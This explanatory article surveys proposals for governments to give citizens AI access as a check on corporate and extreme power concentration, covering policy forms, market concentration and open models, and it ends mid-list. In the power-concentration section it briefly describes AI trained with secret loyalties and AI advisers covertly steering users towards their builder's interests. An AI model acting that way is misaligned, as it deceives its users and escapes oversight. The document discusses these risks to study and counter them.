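# Government provision of AI to all citizens as a counterweight to corporate concentration

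## What the proposal is and where it came from

Government provision of AI to citizens is a policy under which the state gives everyone in a country access to a general-purpose AI system that can draft a letter, explain a tax form or write software on request. Supporters argue mainly that if the state guarantees every citizen a capable AI, a few companies or people cannot keep the most powerful systems, and the advantages that go with them, for themselves. This claim has a social part, that everyone should have the service, and a political part, that wide provision reduces the power of the leading firms. A policy can achieve one without the other. For example, a government could put an AI assistant on every phone in the country and make the company that owns the assistant richer and harder to challenge.

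### Four policies under one name

Politicians and commentators use phrases such as "public AI" and "AI for all" for at least four policies, which differ in who gets access and who ends up in control.

The quickest way for a state to provide AI is to buy subscriptions from a leading firm and hand them out, possibly for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time. Citizens gain access, but the firm keeps as much control as before. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a survey of government programmes from Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, calls this kind of arrangement "outsourced provision". It warns that contracts with dominant firms can entrench those firms and leave the state dependent on them. Outsourcing also erodes the expertise the state would need to write a better contract next time. A state buying for its whole population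 does have some bargaining power, but only if it can credibly go elsewhere.

A government can instead pay domestic firms to run a service. Access can be just as wide and the number of suppliers may grow, but control stays private. Under India's national AI programme, IndiaAI, ten bidding companies supply more than 18,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI calculation) at discounted rates for an initial 36 months, and keep ownership of them. In a separate competition for public-service applications, the developers keep the intellectual property and the government gets the right to deploy the finished product for four years. Sitaraman and Parek note that some of the country's most powerful business groups are involved, so the programme may strengthen established firms although it was meant to build up new ones.

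The state can also build and run its own model. A public body then decides how to train the system and what to charge, so this policy has the best claim to reduce firms' control as well as widen access. It also requires the most money and skill, every year. If a government trains a model and only publishes it, most citizens still have nothing they can use.

Finally, a government can offer compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, only to researchers, so citizens get nothing directly. This might weaken firms' control over time if universities and small companies use the compute to build alternatives, but that depends on who owns it. The United States runs a pilot of a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). When Sitaraman and Parek examined the pilot, its resources were mostly donated by the industry: computing from Amazon's cloud division, and model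 access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Taking shares in AI companies is a different policy. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a sovereign wealth fund take 50% of the stock of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that a government holding half the stock would profit from the companies' growth and so have a reason to go easy on them. They also distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", the idea that each country needs its own AI infrastructure. In their view, that label is often a sales pitch by large technology companies that brings public spending without public control.

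### The AI stack

An AI service reaches its user through a chain of suppliers, which the industry calls the AI stack. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) divides the stack into four layers.

- **Hardware** is the bottom layer: the chips, the factories that make them, and the lithography machines that the factories need in order to print the circuits.
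- **Cloud computing** consists of the data centres in which the chips run, along with the servers and networks that connect them.
- **Models** come next. This layer includes the data from which a model learns, the model itself and the means of reaching it. A developer can download some models from a public hub. Others stay on their owner's machines, and the developer can only send requests to them through an application programming interface, or API.
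- **Applications** are what the user sees.

A question typed into ChatGPT in 2023 could go to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured. At least four companies had a part in the answer, though the user saw only one brand, and at several stages of this supply chain customers had very few suppliers to choose from.

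AI models need computing power for both training and inference. Training means adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well, and the developer pays most of the cost before anyone uses the model. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), Schneier and Sanders put the computing bill for one training run of a competitive language model at upward of $100 million. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and it is an ongoing cost that grows with every user and every question.

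Freely available models do not by themselves give every citizen access to AI. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but someone has to load them onto suitable chips and pay for the electricity and upkeep. A good laptop can run a small model, but a model near the frontier needs data-centre hardware, and serving millions of people takes a great deal of it. Someone with an old phone and no technical training therefore gains very little from being able to download a model.

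*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that open models leave the hardware and cloud layers unchanged, and that the owners of those layers can profit from work that others release openly. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a paid cloud database built on the work of the open-source project MongoDB. Builders of public models face the same problem, according to *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* (Public AI Network, 2024), a white paper from a coalition of advocates and researchers. Without public compute, these builders can reach the public only by releasing their models openly. Hosting companies then earn money from the models while the builders seek grants. A government that promises access to everyone therefore has to keep paying for inference, whichever model it picks.

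Supporters disagree about which layer of AI the state should provide. Schneier and Sanders want a public model and see no need for public chips, clouds or consumer applications. Sitaraman and Narechania want the public effort to go into cloud infrastructure and data, so that others can build models without renting from the dominant firms. If a public model runs on a rented cloud, the government still pays the cloud's owner. A public cloud doesn't give citizens an assistant until somebody builds one on it. Even public compute relies on private chips, and buying them can create a lasting dependence on the supplier. Sitaraman and Parek recount that the designers of Dawn, a publicly funded supercomputer at Cambridge, bought Intel processors partly because they feared that Nvidia's proprietary software would tie them permanently to Nvidia's hardware.

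### What makes something a public option

Americans know the phrase "public option" mainly from arguments over health insurance. *The Public Option* (Sitaraman and Alstott, 2019) defines it more generally as a government programme that "provides an important service at a reasonable cost" and "coexists, quite peaceably, with one or more private options" for the same service.

The post office is an everyday example of a public service that competes with private firms. An American can send a parcel through the Postal Service or FedEx. The Postal Service serves people whom a private firm might find unprofitable, and it gives everyone else an alternative if private prices rise. Supporters expect a public AI to do both. The post office is a better comparison than the public library, the other standard example, because each parcel and each AI request costs money to handle, while a library can lend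 the same book repeatedly at little extra cost.

Writers disagree about how broadly the term applies. Sitaraman and Parek reserve it for programmes that the state both funds and runs. Kahn (2026), in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit*, also includes public insurance and public finance for private providers. Paying domestic firms to run an AI service could qualify under her definition but is outsourcing under the narrower one. The difference matters in practice because a publicly financed private service need not compete with private suppliers at all. The narrower definition is more useful for testing whether public provision disciplines the market.

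"Public AI" is a broader term that covers AI models, computing or services that public bodies fund, provide or govern for general use. Some supporters extend it further. *Public AI*, a white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, replaces the yes-or-no definition with six levels of "publicness". The scale starts with commercial firms that share open software. OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is near the top but relies on commercial computing. Spain's Alia is at the top because its data, models and machines are all public. Schneier and Sanders would not accept a non-profit as a substitute for the state. They argue that donors and managers can change a non-profit's purpose without asking the public, and they cite OpenAI's history as proof.

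Universal access is a state guarantee that every citizen can use a general-purpose AI, whoever built it. This is a separate commitment from public AI. A government can meet the guarantee by buying subscriptions, without creating any public AI. Research compute can be public AI even if most citizens have no access to it.

### How the idea developed

The early proposals were for researchers. In November 2019, Ben Gansky, Michael Martin and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in the *New York Times* that AI was too important to leave to Google and Facebook, and called for a public research consortium. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the case for public AI, lists their proposal among the precursors of the idea.

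OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave the public an AI product to debate. In April 2023 Schneier, Henry Farrell and Nathan Sanders published an essay in *Slate* calling for an AI "available to all citizens" and outside the control of a large technology monopoly. Two months later, *Foreign Policy* published *Build AI by the People, for the People*, to which the Public AI Network traces the phrase "public AI". In it, Schneier and Sanders asked the US government to fund and direct its own models, as an open platform on which small businesses, non-profits and individuals could build. They rejected the cheaper option of licensing models from large technology companies, because a licence would give the public no real insight into how the companies trained the models and no control over them.

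In October 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator supplied the legal and economic framework. Narechania and Sitaraman presented public options alongside older tools of utility regulation, such as rules that stop a cloud provider from favouring its own products. In a companion paper, listed by Vanderbilt University's *Project on Public Options and Governance*, Sitaraman and Ramsay Eyre proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service to build expertise inside government. In a poll released by the centre and reported in the Economic Security Project's *New Poll* (2023), 75% of Americans thought that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta should not have so much power and should not be allowed to control the AI industry. The figure warrants some caution because the centre was also proposing the remedy.

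By 2024 the proposal covered ordinary users. *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) called for a federal agency dedicated to AI. The Public AI Network went further on access, arguing that some AI capabilities matter so much for taking part in public life that everyone should have them free or at cost. Its survey of existing projects found public computing schemes and a few public models, including Singapore's SEA-LION for South-East Asian languages. The survey listed "None, Yet" under public AI utilities, meaning complete services that could compete with OpenAI's.

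The two white papers of May 2025, from Vanderbilt and Bertelsmann, examined what governments were already doing and how they might do it better. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from Harvard's Ash Center, summarised the case for public AI for officials and presented it as a counterbalance to corporate concentration. The first national programmes for citizens rather than laboratories date from 2026. They are in Malta and South Korea, where "AI for All" is due to launch on 15 December.

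### Where people disagree

Most of the writers above support the proposal because they worry about market power. They argue that too few firms supply a service on which everyone will depend, and that a public supplier would give customers an alternative. Other supporters fear the more serious danger of extreme power concentration, in which a very small group controls most economic and political power with no effective check. They see wide access to AI as a way to stop everyone else from falling helplessly behind.

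Members of the market-power camp disagree about what a public system is for. Sanders and Schneier want it to set a baseline that private products must match or beat to win business. *Public AI: Policies for democratic and sustainable AI infrastructures*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that draws on the Bertelsmann paper, rejects competition with commercial systems as a goal and argues for reducing dependence on them.

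Some competition scholars and economists doubt that government provision would solve the problem of corporate concentration, and fear that it would displace private investment. Other critics worry that power would move from the companies to the state, or that giving everyone a highly capable system would give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them.

Much of the dispute is about three questions of fact. The first is whether a public supplier would lead private ones to cut prices or improve quality. The second is whether a government can supply a system good enough for people to choose it. Schneier and Sanders conceded in 2023 that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, and thought broad access was worth it, but a system that few people choose would put little pressure on private suppliers. The third is whether the people who get access would gain any power from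 it, or only a useful tool whose terms someone else still sets.

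## The argument from market power

Narechania and Sitaraman give the most detailed version of the market-power argument for public AI. They point out that most new AI applications depend on the same small group of firms further down the AI stack, even though new applications appear constantly and make the industry look competitive.

### Where the concentration lies

The hardware layer has the fewest suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the smallest chips, and it charges up to $200 million for each. Only TSMC and Samsung can manufacture the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI developers buy. In the cloud layer, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are far ahead of a long tail of smaller providers. Narechania and Sitaraman gathered these estimates of market share:

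| Market | Leading firms | Share | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the smallest chips | ASML | Sole supplier | 2022 |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC | 58.5% | 2022 |
| | Samsung | 15.8% | 2022 |
| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia | 80–95% | 2023 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon | 30–40% | About 2021 |
| | Microsoft | About 20% | About 2021 |

These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry. The cloud estimates predate ChatGPT, and the range for Nvidia comes from 2023 press reports. The figures show how few suppliers the industry had when the boom began, but not each firm's market share in 2026. Nvidia has since become enormously valuable, and in June 2026 Sanders and Schneier wrote of its "first $5tn in value". But a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, not its share of sales, and Nvidia's largest customers want to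 depend on it less. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all begun to design their own AI chips by 2023.

The market for models has turned out more open than Narechania and Sitaraman expected. They thought that in some fields, and perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models (the general-purpose models on which developers build) would emerge for each type of use. By 2026 there were at least five strong families of open-weight language models alone. In the conference paper *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) name Qwen, DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Nemotron and Kimi, each from a different company. They also report that open models are adopted far less than the products of OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument is therefore stronger for chips and cloud computing, where customers have few suppliers to choose from, than for models, where they have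 alternatives even if most don't use them.

### Why so few firms supply these layers

The most obvious cause of concentration is the cost of entry. According to one estimate that Narechania and Sitaraman cite, Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, to offer ChatGPT to every Bing user. At the 2023 price of about $200,000 per server, that comes to at least $4 billion for the servers alone. For Google, which answers many more searches, the estimate was $80 billion. A large company can spread this spending over hundreds of millions of users, while a new one has to raise the money before it has any users.

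Customers also find it hard to leave a cloud provider. They may have to rewrite their software and hire engineers who know the new system, and the old provider may charge an "egress fee" for moving their data out. Some businesses have said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch. Developers tend to learn the systems of the largest clouds and build products for them, which attracts more customers.

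Early success may also improve some models, because a model that keeps learning from its users gets better as more people use it, and a better model attracts more people. Narechania argues in earlier work that this can make machine learning a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The effect should be strongest for systems that continue to learn after release. The number of competing model families in 2026 suggests that the effect has not yet shut out new developers.

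The largest companies are vertically integrated, meaning that they own several layers of the AI supply chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Microsoft acquired a similar range through its investment in OpenAI, and Nvidia has expanded from chips into cloud services. As a result, a start-up with a good model may have to rent its computing power from a direct competitor.

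Vertical integration can have advantages. A company that controls both its chips and its data centres can design a processor for one repetitive task, such as inference, and run that task more cheaply. Narechania and Sitaraman accept this and leave open whether the law should separate the hardware and cloud layers. They are more confident that a company with power in one layer can use it against its customers in another.

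### What harms they expect

Some of the harms that Narechania and Sitaraman describe had already happened when they wrote. TSMC gave Apple priority during a chip shortage while makers of networking and computer chips waited. Microsoft threatened to cut off smaller search engines that used its licensed search index to train their own AI. Cloud providers such as Amazon were earning margins of around 30%. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the 50 largest public software companies could add about $100 billion to their combined market value by running their own data centres, but most stayed with their cloud providers because moving is difficult and expensive. High margins are what one would expect if customers cannot easily leave, though they don't prove abuse, since data centres need a lot of capital.

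The other harms are mostly predictions, drawn from the history of railways, telephone networks and computer operating systems. A company that sells access to its model could charge outside developers more than it charges its own product team, or give its own team the new version first. Investors might then avoid start-ups whose products the company could copy, an area economists call a "kill zone". The owner of a cancer-diagnosis program with no rival would also have less reason to spend money on accuracy, and if many hospitals relied on the same faulty model, they would all make the same mistakes. Narechania and Sitaraman write that it is not obvious that even ASML, the most complete monopoly in the stack, has overcharged or refused to supply anyone.

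Proponents also expect political harm. Large companies lobby on taxes and labour law as well as on their own products, and political scientists have found that business groups have an outsized influence on American policy. If people get much of their information through a few models, the owners of those models gain another kind of influence. These worries overlap with the fear of extreme power concentration, but they apply even without a dramatic leap in what AI can do.

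### Where a public option fits among the remedies

The usual remedy for monopoly is antitrust law, under which the government or a competitor sues a firm for abusing its position. Narechania and Sitaraman support such cases but think they will be too slow and too hard to win. A competitor that accuses a firm of selling below cost to drive rivals out of business must show that the firm could later recover its losses. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that AT&T, which sold internet connections both wholesale and retail, had no duty to offer rivals terms on which they could compete. Even a successful case covers only one company, and by the time it ends, that company's customers may have no other supplier.

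So they prefer policies that shape the market in advance. A structural separation rule would stop a company that owns one layer of the AI industry from competing with its customers in another. Non-discrimination rules would require the company to treat all customers alike, and interoperability rules would make it easier to switch providers. Governments can also subsidise new suppliers. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to the chip industry, though subsidies can entrench dominant firms if those firms receive most of the money. Another option is a cooperative owned by its customers.

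A public option adds a supplier, which the regulatory rules cannot do. Narechania and Sitaraman expect this to increase competition and guarantee a basic level of open access, on which other developers can build. They present the public option as a complement to regulation. A practical reason to combine the two is that few of Amazon's customers will use a public cloud, however cheap, if moving their data and software is very expensive.

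### How a public supplier is meant to work

Suppose a small company sells a tutoring app and rents its model from a large firm that also sells a tutoring app. The large firm raises the price and keeps its best model for its own product. With no other supplier, the small company has to accept the terms or close. If a public supplier offers a good enough model to everyone on the same terms, the small company can switch. It may not even need to, because the large firm now risks losing customers if it pushes them too far. The threat of leaving is credible only if the public supplier has spare capacity and the app can run on the public system without a costly rewrite.

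The public service should also affect the price and quality of private services, even for customers who never consider switching to it. Narechania and Sitaraman write that it would set "an effective price floor". The phrase is confusing because economists use "floor" for a minimum price, and the intended effect is closer to a maximum. If the public service costs $10 a month, a private firm will struggle to charge $15 for something no better. The word does fit quality, since few people will pay for a private service that is worse than a cheap public one. Both effects are stronger when the services are more similar. A public model that can draft letters but cannot write reliable software would put downward pressure on the price of letter-writing tools but not programming tools.

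A third benefit is information about costs. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a cloud company's prices reflect its expenses or its market power. A public body that runs its own data centre knows what it pays for chips, electricity and staff, and a regulator can compare private prices with those figures. Economists call this yardstick competition. The comparison is misleading if the public service has hidden subsidies, such as donated chips or free use of a university's buildings. Narechania and Sitaraman also point out that when a vertically integrated company says its chips and cloud must stay together for technical reasons, regulators struggle to separate the engineering from the commercial motive. Engineers who run a similar public system would be better placed to judge such claims.

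Running a service also lets the state keep expertise that it loses when it outsources. The staff of a public supplier could also advise on contracts and regulation. Unlike the effect on prices, this benefit doesn't require many users, so even an unpopular public model might leave the government better informed, provided the government employs the engineers itself. These are all predictions about how firms and officials will behave, and only experience with public suppliers in other markets can test them.

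### What the public model should be

Sanders and Schneier apply the same reasoning to models. They want a public model, run by federal or state institutions under democratic control, to set a standard for conduct as well as price. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built. The team used appropriately licensed data and trained the model on an existing public supercomputer that uses renewable energy. Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, but they value it because it is far more transparent and complies with European rules on matters such as copyright.

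They present Apertus as a possible example of how a public institution can press companies to behave responsibly, but they don't name a company that has changed its conduct in response. Such pressure needs customers who care enough about transparency to accept a weaker model. Governments and universities might do so, particularly if their purchasing rules require transparency, but most individuals probably would not.

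The journalist Ezra Klein set a more ambitious target in a *New York Times* column on 31 May 2026. *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a summary of the column by Anthropic's Claude model, lists five proposals:

- a publicly controlled model at the level of the frontier;
- subsidised compute for universities and public agencies, which are falling behind institutions such as Goldman Sachs;
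- guaranteed government purchases of AI-based solutions to public problems, on the pattern of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that bought Covid vaccines in advance;
- AI that helps citizens find their way through government services;
- public money for new, clean datasets.

According to the summary, Klein is mainly concerned that politicians discuss how to prevent harm from AI and neglect what it could do for the public. He points to AI's success in predicting protein shapes, which relied on the Protein Data Bank, an archive publicly funded since the 1970s. The example supports his case for public data better than his case for a public model, because it shows private developers making good use of a public resource.

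Only some of the agenda would reduce market power. A public frontier model would compete directly with the leading companies and restrain their prices more than a model like Apertus could, but it would cost much more. Guaranteed purchases could increase market power if the leading companies won most of the contracts.

### Sharing profits and shaping the technology

The main alternative to a public option on the American left is public ownership of AI companies. Bernie Sanders's plan for a sovereign wealth fund would give the government half the stock in each company, with voting shares and equal representation on the board, so that it could block decisions that hurt citizens. The public would also receive a large part of the wealth that AI creates.

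Sanders and Schneier share both aims but think owning stock puts those aims in conflict. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, a public fund's holding would double in value, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips as much as any private investor does. The government would also have reasons to tolerate the mistreatment of workers and protect the company from competitors. Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that those stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener, and that dependence on the companies has held the government back on climate policy. They make a similar criticism of American public pension funds, whose legal duty to earn returns takes priority over influencing the companies they invest in.

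The Norwegian example is suggestive but hard to interpret, because Norway's government also earns a great deal from oil production and would have a reason for caution even if its fund held no oil shares.

Sanders and Schneier would use taxes to share the profits and a public model, alongside direct regulation, to influence how the technology develops. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on the energy that data centres use, and others have suggested a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Separating the two aims reduces the government's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because a government that taxes data centres collects more when they multiply. The government would also give up the influence that comes with board seats. With half the seats on a company's board, it could try to stop the release of a dangerous product, which competing through a public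 model would not let it do.

B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, also supports public AI but objects to shares in AI companies. In the Mother Jones interview *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), Cavello says partial ownership is the wrong focus when the economic future of these systems is so uncertain. Cavello would rather spread the ability to build AI, so that the big companies "aren't the only players in town", and says much of that work relies on open-source models that anyone can adapt.

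### Why free model weights are not enough

Open-weight models do not give everyone access to AI, partly because of the cost of inference, and Tan and colleagues add several other reasons. To turn a raw model into a useful assistant, developers have to train it further on examples and human feedback and connect it to tools such as search. Companies often keep that work private even when they publish the model's weights (its trained parameters).

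Users' questions are valuable too, because when someone corrects a chatbot or rephrases a question, its owner learns where the model fails. OpenAI can collect this information from everyone who uses ChatGPT. If ten companies host the same open model, each collects only part of the information, and the model's developer may see none of it. Tan and colleagues expect this to give closed models a growing advantage. A public inference service could collect the information in one place and share it with developers of open models. It would also hold a record of what many citizens had asked, so it would need strict privacy rules.

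Volunteers may even help to improve the closed models. Many open-source programmers now use AI coding assistants, and the cheapest way to use the best ones is usually a monthly subscription to the AI company's own software. Using the same models through an open-source tool can cost several times as much. The programmers' corrections and preferences therefore go to the company rather than to open projects that could learn from them.

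Free models also depend on decisions that companies can reverse. Many other projects have built on Meta's Llama models, but the Llama licence contains restrictions and Meta can revoke it. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Meta is moving towards closed models, and note that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code programming tool in April 2026. A company cannot easily recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new models, and old ones lose value quickly as others improve.

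Non-profit projects have not filled the gap. In January 2026, users of Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, were downloading one version of Llama about 6 million times a month. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000 monthly downloads, and a recent version of OLMo had 170,000. The exception was CLAP, a model from the non-profit LAION that links language and sound, with 14 million. LAION had used public supercomputers, and Tan and colleagues take its success as evidence that public support can help a non-profit match private firms. But downloads are a crude measure, because one hosting company can serve millions of people from a single copy. CLAP is also a specialised tool, so its popularity is weak evidence that a public body could match a general-purpose assistant.

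Tan and colleagues want public funding for the whole service, including inference and further training, from institutions that answer to the public. They argue that regulation can forbid harmful conduct but does little to guarantee that anyone can use a good model. They don't necessarily ask for new money, since governments could redirect some of their current AI spending. The closest example to their proposal is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools donated computing from several countries and is the main host for Apertus. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, which campaigns for such services.

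Tan and colleagues acknowledge that public inference would benefit Meta and other companies that release open models, because cheaper inference leaves more of the profit for whoever sells the applications.

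## The argument from extreme concentration of power

The market-power argument is based on the assumption that AI companies will still have to heed customers, courts and voters. People who fear extreme concentration of power doubt this, because they worry that AI could replace most human workers and that whoever controls it could then ignore everyone else. Wide access to AI is one of several remedies they discuss. The danger they describe depends on systems more capable than those of 2026, so much of the argument is a forecast.

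### Why the powerful have needed other people

Rulers need people to work in their economies and fight in their armies. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that this gives citizens bargaining power, because they can remove leaders who neglect them. Similarly, companies that need very able staff have to pay them well.

AI that did the same work more cheaply would end this dependence. Drago and Laine expect that powerful actors would then lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. They call this the "intelligence curse", a phrase that echoes the "resource curse". In the original essay, Drago compares the future owners of AI with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from their citizens. These states tend to do worse than others at raising ordinary people's living standards. A government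 that can pay its soldiers out of oil revenue has less need of educated workers, and Drago expects AI revenue to create the same incentive, with far higher stakes.

One reader of the series on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much about resources and institutions. Norway does show that a government with a large resource income can keep investing in its people. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the example doesn't show what happens when a government needs no workers.

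Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies similar reasoning to large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. The leaders of such projects have to convince many people that the work is at least acceptable. A small group with an AI workforce could skip that step. Hadshar adds that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all the economic and military work, since people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

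Nobody knows how soon this could happen. In a survey that Hadshar cites, researchers who had published in leading AI journals gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116. The questions are similar, so the large gap between the answers is a reason not to rely on either date. But partial automation could matter much earlier. About half of world income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so even a modest shift from workers to the owners of AI would move a great deal of money.

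### How a small group could take control

Power is unequally distributed today but still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. Hadshar describes several ways in which AI could change this, and thinks they would be most dangerous together.

A small group might use AI to seize a government by force. Military AI could be trained to obey one official instead of the law, its developer could give it a secret loyalty, or an attacker could hack many systems at once. The group might not need many people. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Mature democracies almost never have coups, but plotters there have always needed many people to help them or stand aside, and AI could remove that need. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar from the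 research organisation Forethought, examines this danger at greater length.

A company or country might also become too rich for anyone to restrain. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or employed. In the most extreme version, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined. That would be hard to do, and would require much more than a government's dependence on a few large taxpayers. Hadshar notes that the country or company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

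The danger most relevant to universal access is that people lose the ability to see what is happening. They may rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, whether by design or through careless training. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which gains seats on a powerful US government council. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it, most of which were built by the two merging companies. The advisers argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest, so access to AI makes these citizens easier to control.

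### From the threat to universal access

The argument for giving everyone an AI needs four premises to get from this threat to its conclusion:

1. Powerful AI will be a main source of economic and political power.
2. By default, a few companies or governments will hold the most powerful systems.
3. The state can give every citizen a comparable system.
4. People will use these systems to watch the powerful, bargain with them and compete against them.
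5. Therefore no small group will be able to dominate everyone else.

Hadshar, Drago and Laine accept that AI could become a main source of power, and that a few people could end up holding that power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the programmer and AI researcher Jeremy Howard accepts this only conditionally. If AI reaches a limit, a few firms may dominate a valuable market, which he thinks society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the question of who has full access becomes urgent.

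Writers who expect AI to concentrate power give different reasons. Hadshar stresses the cost of building AI and the possibility that a company using AI to do its research could improve its systems too fast for competitors to catch up. Howard, replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for advanced models, thought such regulation would leave a few companies in control of them. Drago and Laine fear that an AI catastrophe would lead governments to centralise the technology.

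Hadshar also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Competition could keep good models on sale, and progress could be slow enough for others to catch up. Several families of open-weight models were available by 2026, which is some evidence for this view, but it doesn't show what would happen if one developer pulled far ahead.

None of these writers proposes that the state provide a comparable system to everyone. Hadshar recommends sharing the best capabilities widely whenever this is safe and, when it isn't, giving access to several trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. Drago and Laine want people to hold AI themselves, through open-weight models, tools for adapting them and cheaper hardware, and eventually hope for "a GPU [graphics processor] in every home". Howard also wants open models. Drago and Laine oppose plans to put AI development under a national government, so a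 single state-run service would fit badly with their proposals.

The nearest thing to a plan for universal access is *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The plan works in a cycle:

- Everyone gets a personal AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent.
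- Developers improve the technology by a small amount, so that the new system could not defeat all the existing assistants combined.
- Everyone gets the improved system, and the cycle starts again.

If the leading developer kept an improved system for itself, it would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. The essay leaves it to the leading developer to hand out each improved system, and puts the chance of success at perhaps 1–10%. Keeping each improvement small would require a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules. The essay favours a treaty to pause dangerous AI development instead, because the gradual plan is riskier and doesn't seem easier. The plan also relies on people acting together, since millions of assistants can't counter a powerful company if their owners don't notice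 the danger, or notice it at different times.

A "comparable" system would have to match the leading one in quantity as well as quality. Suppose a government gives every citizen the same model that the leading company uses. One citizen might run a single copy for an hour a day while the company runs a million copies day and night. Equal access to the model doesn't reduce that difference unless the state also pays for a great deal of inference.

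The value of the extra capacity depends on the task. Drago and Laine point out that more intelligence can bring very large rewards in a race to make a scientific discovery or in financial trading. It may add little when success depends on having a particular piece of information. A citizen with a modest system and the right documents could therefore expose a powerful company, even if she could never beat it in the financial markets.

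### What people would do with it

The argument also assumes that people would use AI to check the powerful. Drago and Laine imagine a platform where AI systems collect information about which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they probably wanted. They also think AI could make it cheaper for large groups to negotiate contracts, and that small businesses could compete by adapting models to their local knowledge. Hadshar wants tools that help people reason and coordinate. Whether these proposals would give ordinary users more power is a separate question that requires evidence.

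The hardest part of the argument to explain is how free access to AI would give workers bargaining power. A worker can bargain because her employer needs her work. If an AI can do that work and the employer can rent the same AI, a free account gives her nothing to withhold. Drago and Laine answer that people need "owned rather than borrowed power". A subscription that someone else can cancel is borrowed power in this sense. Drago and Laine want people to control their own data, build up businesses and savings, and eventually have AI agents that act on their personal judgement and earn money for them.

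People would have to build up this ownership while their work still had value, and Drago and Laine expected that period to last at least a few years. They relied partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. On the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of task AI could complete with 50% reliability had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. This faster trend weakens Drago and Laine's timetable but doesn't refute it, because they expected AI to take longer to handle tasks with vague goals and a lot of context than the software tasks METR measures.

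Even if people used AI in all these ways, a small group could still dominate them. People with excellent assistants might expose a corrupt contract, but exposing it wouldn't stop an automated army that obeyed one person. In Hadshar's scenario, Apex's systems secretly favour the company, and less advanced models can't detect it. Giving one independent auditor a top model might protect the public better than giving millions of people a weaker one.

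For this reason Hadshar treats wide access as one measure among many. She also recommends audits for secret loyalties, AI that follows the law, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. She says it is unclear how much of the problem the whole list would solve. Drago and Laine combine wider access with stronger democratic institutions. Both positions support the conclusion that wide access could make domination harder but would not rule it out, which is weaker than the conclusion of the numbered argument.

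### Access without control

Companies often say that they are "democratising" AI when they make it easier to use. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, identify four meanings of the word:

- Democratising use means making AI available to more people, for example through lower prices or simpler software.
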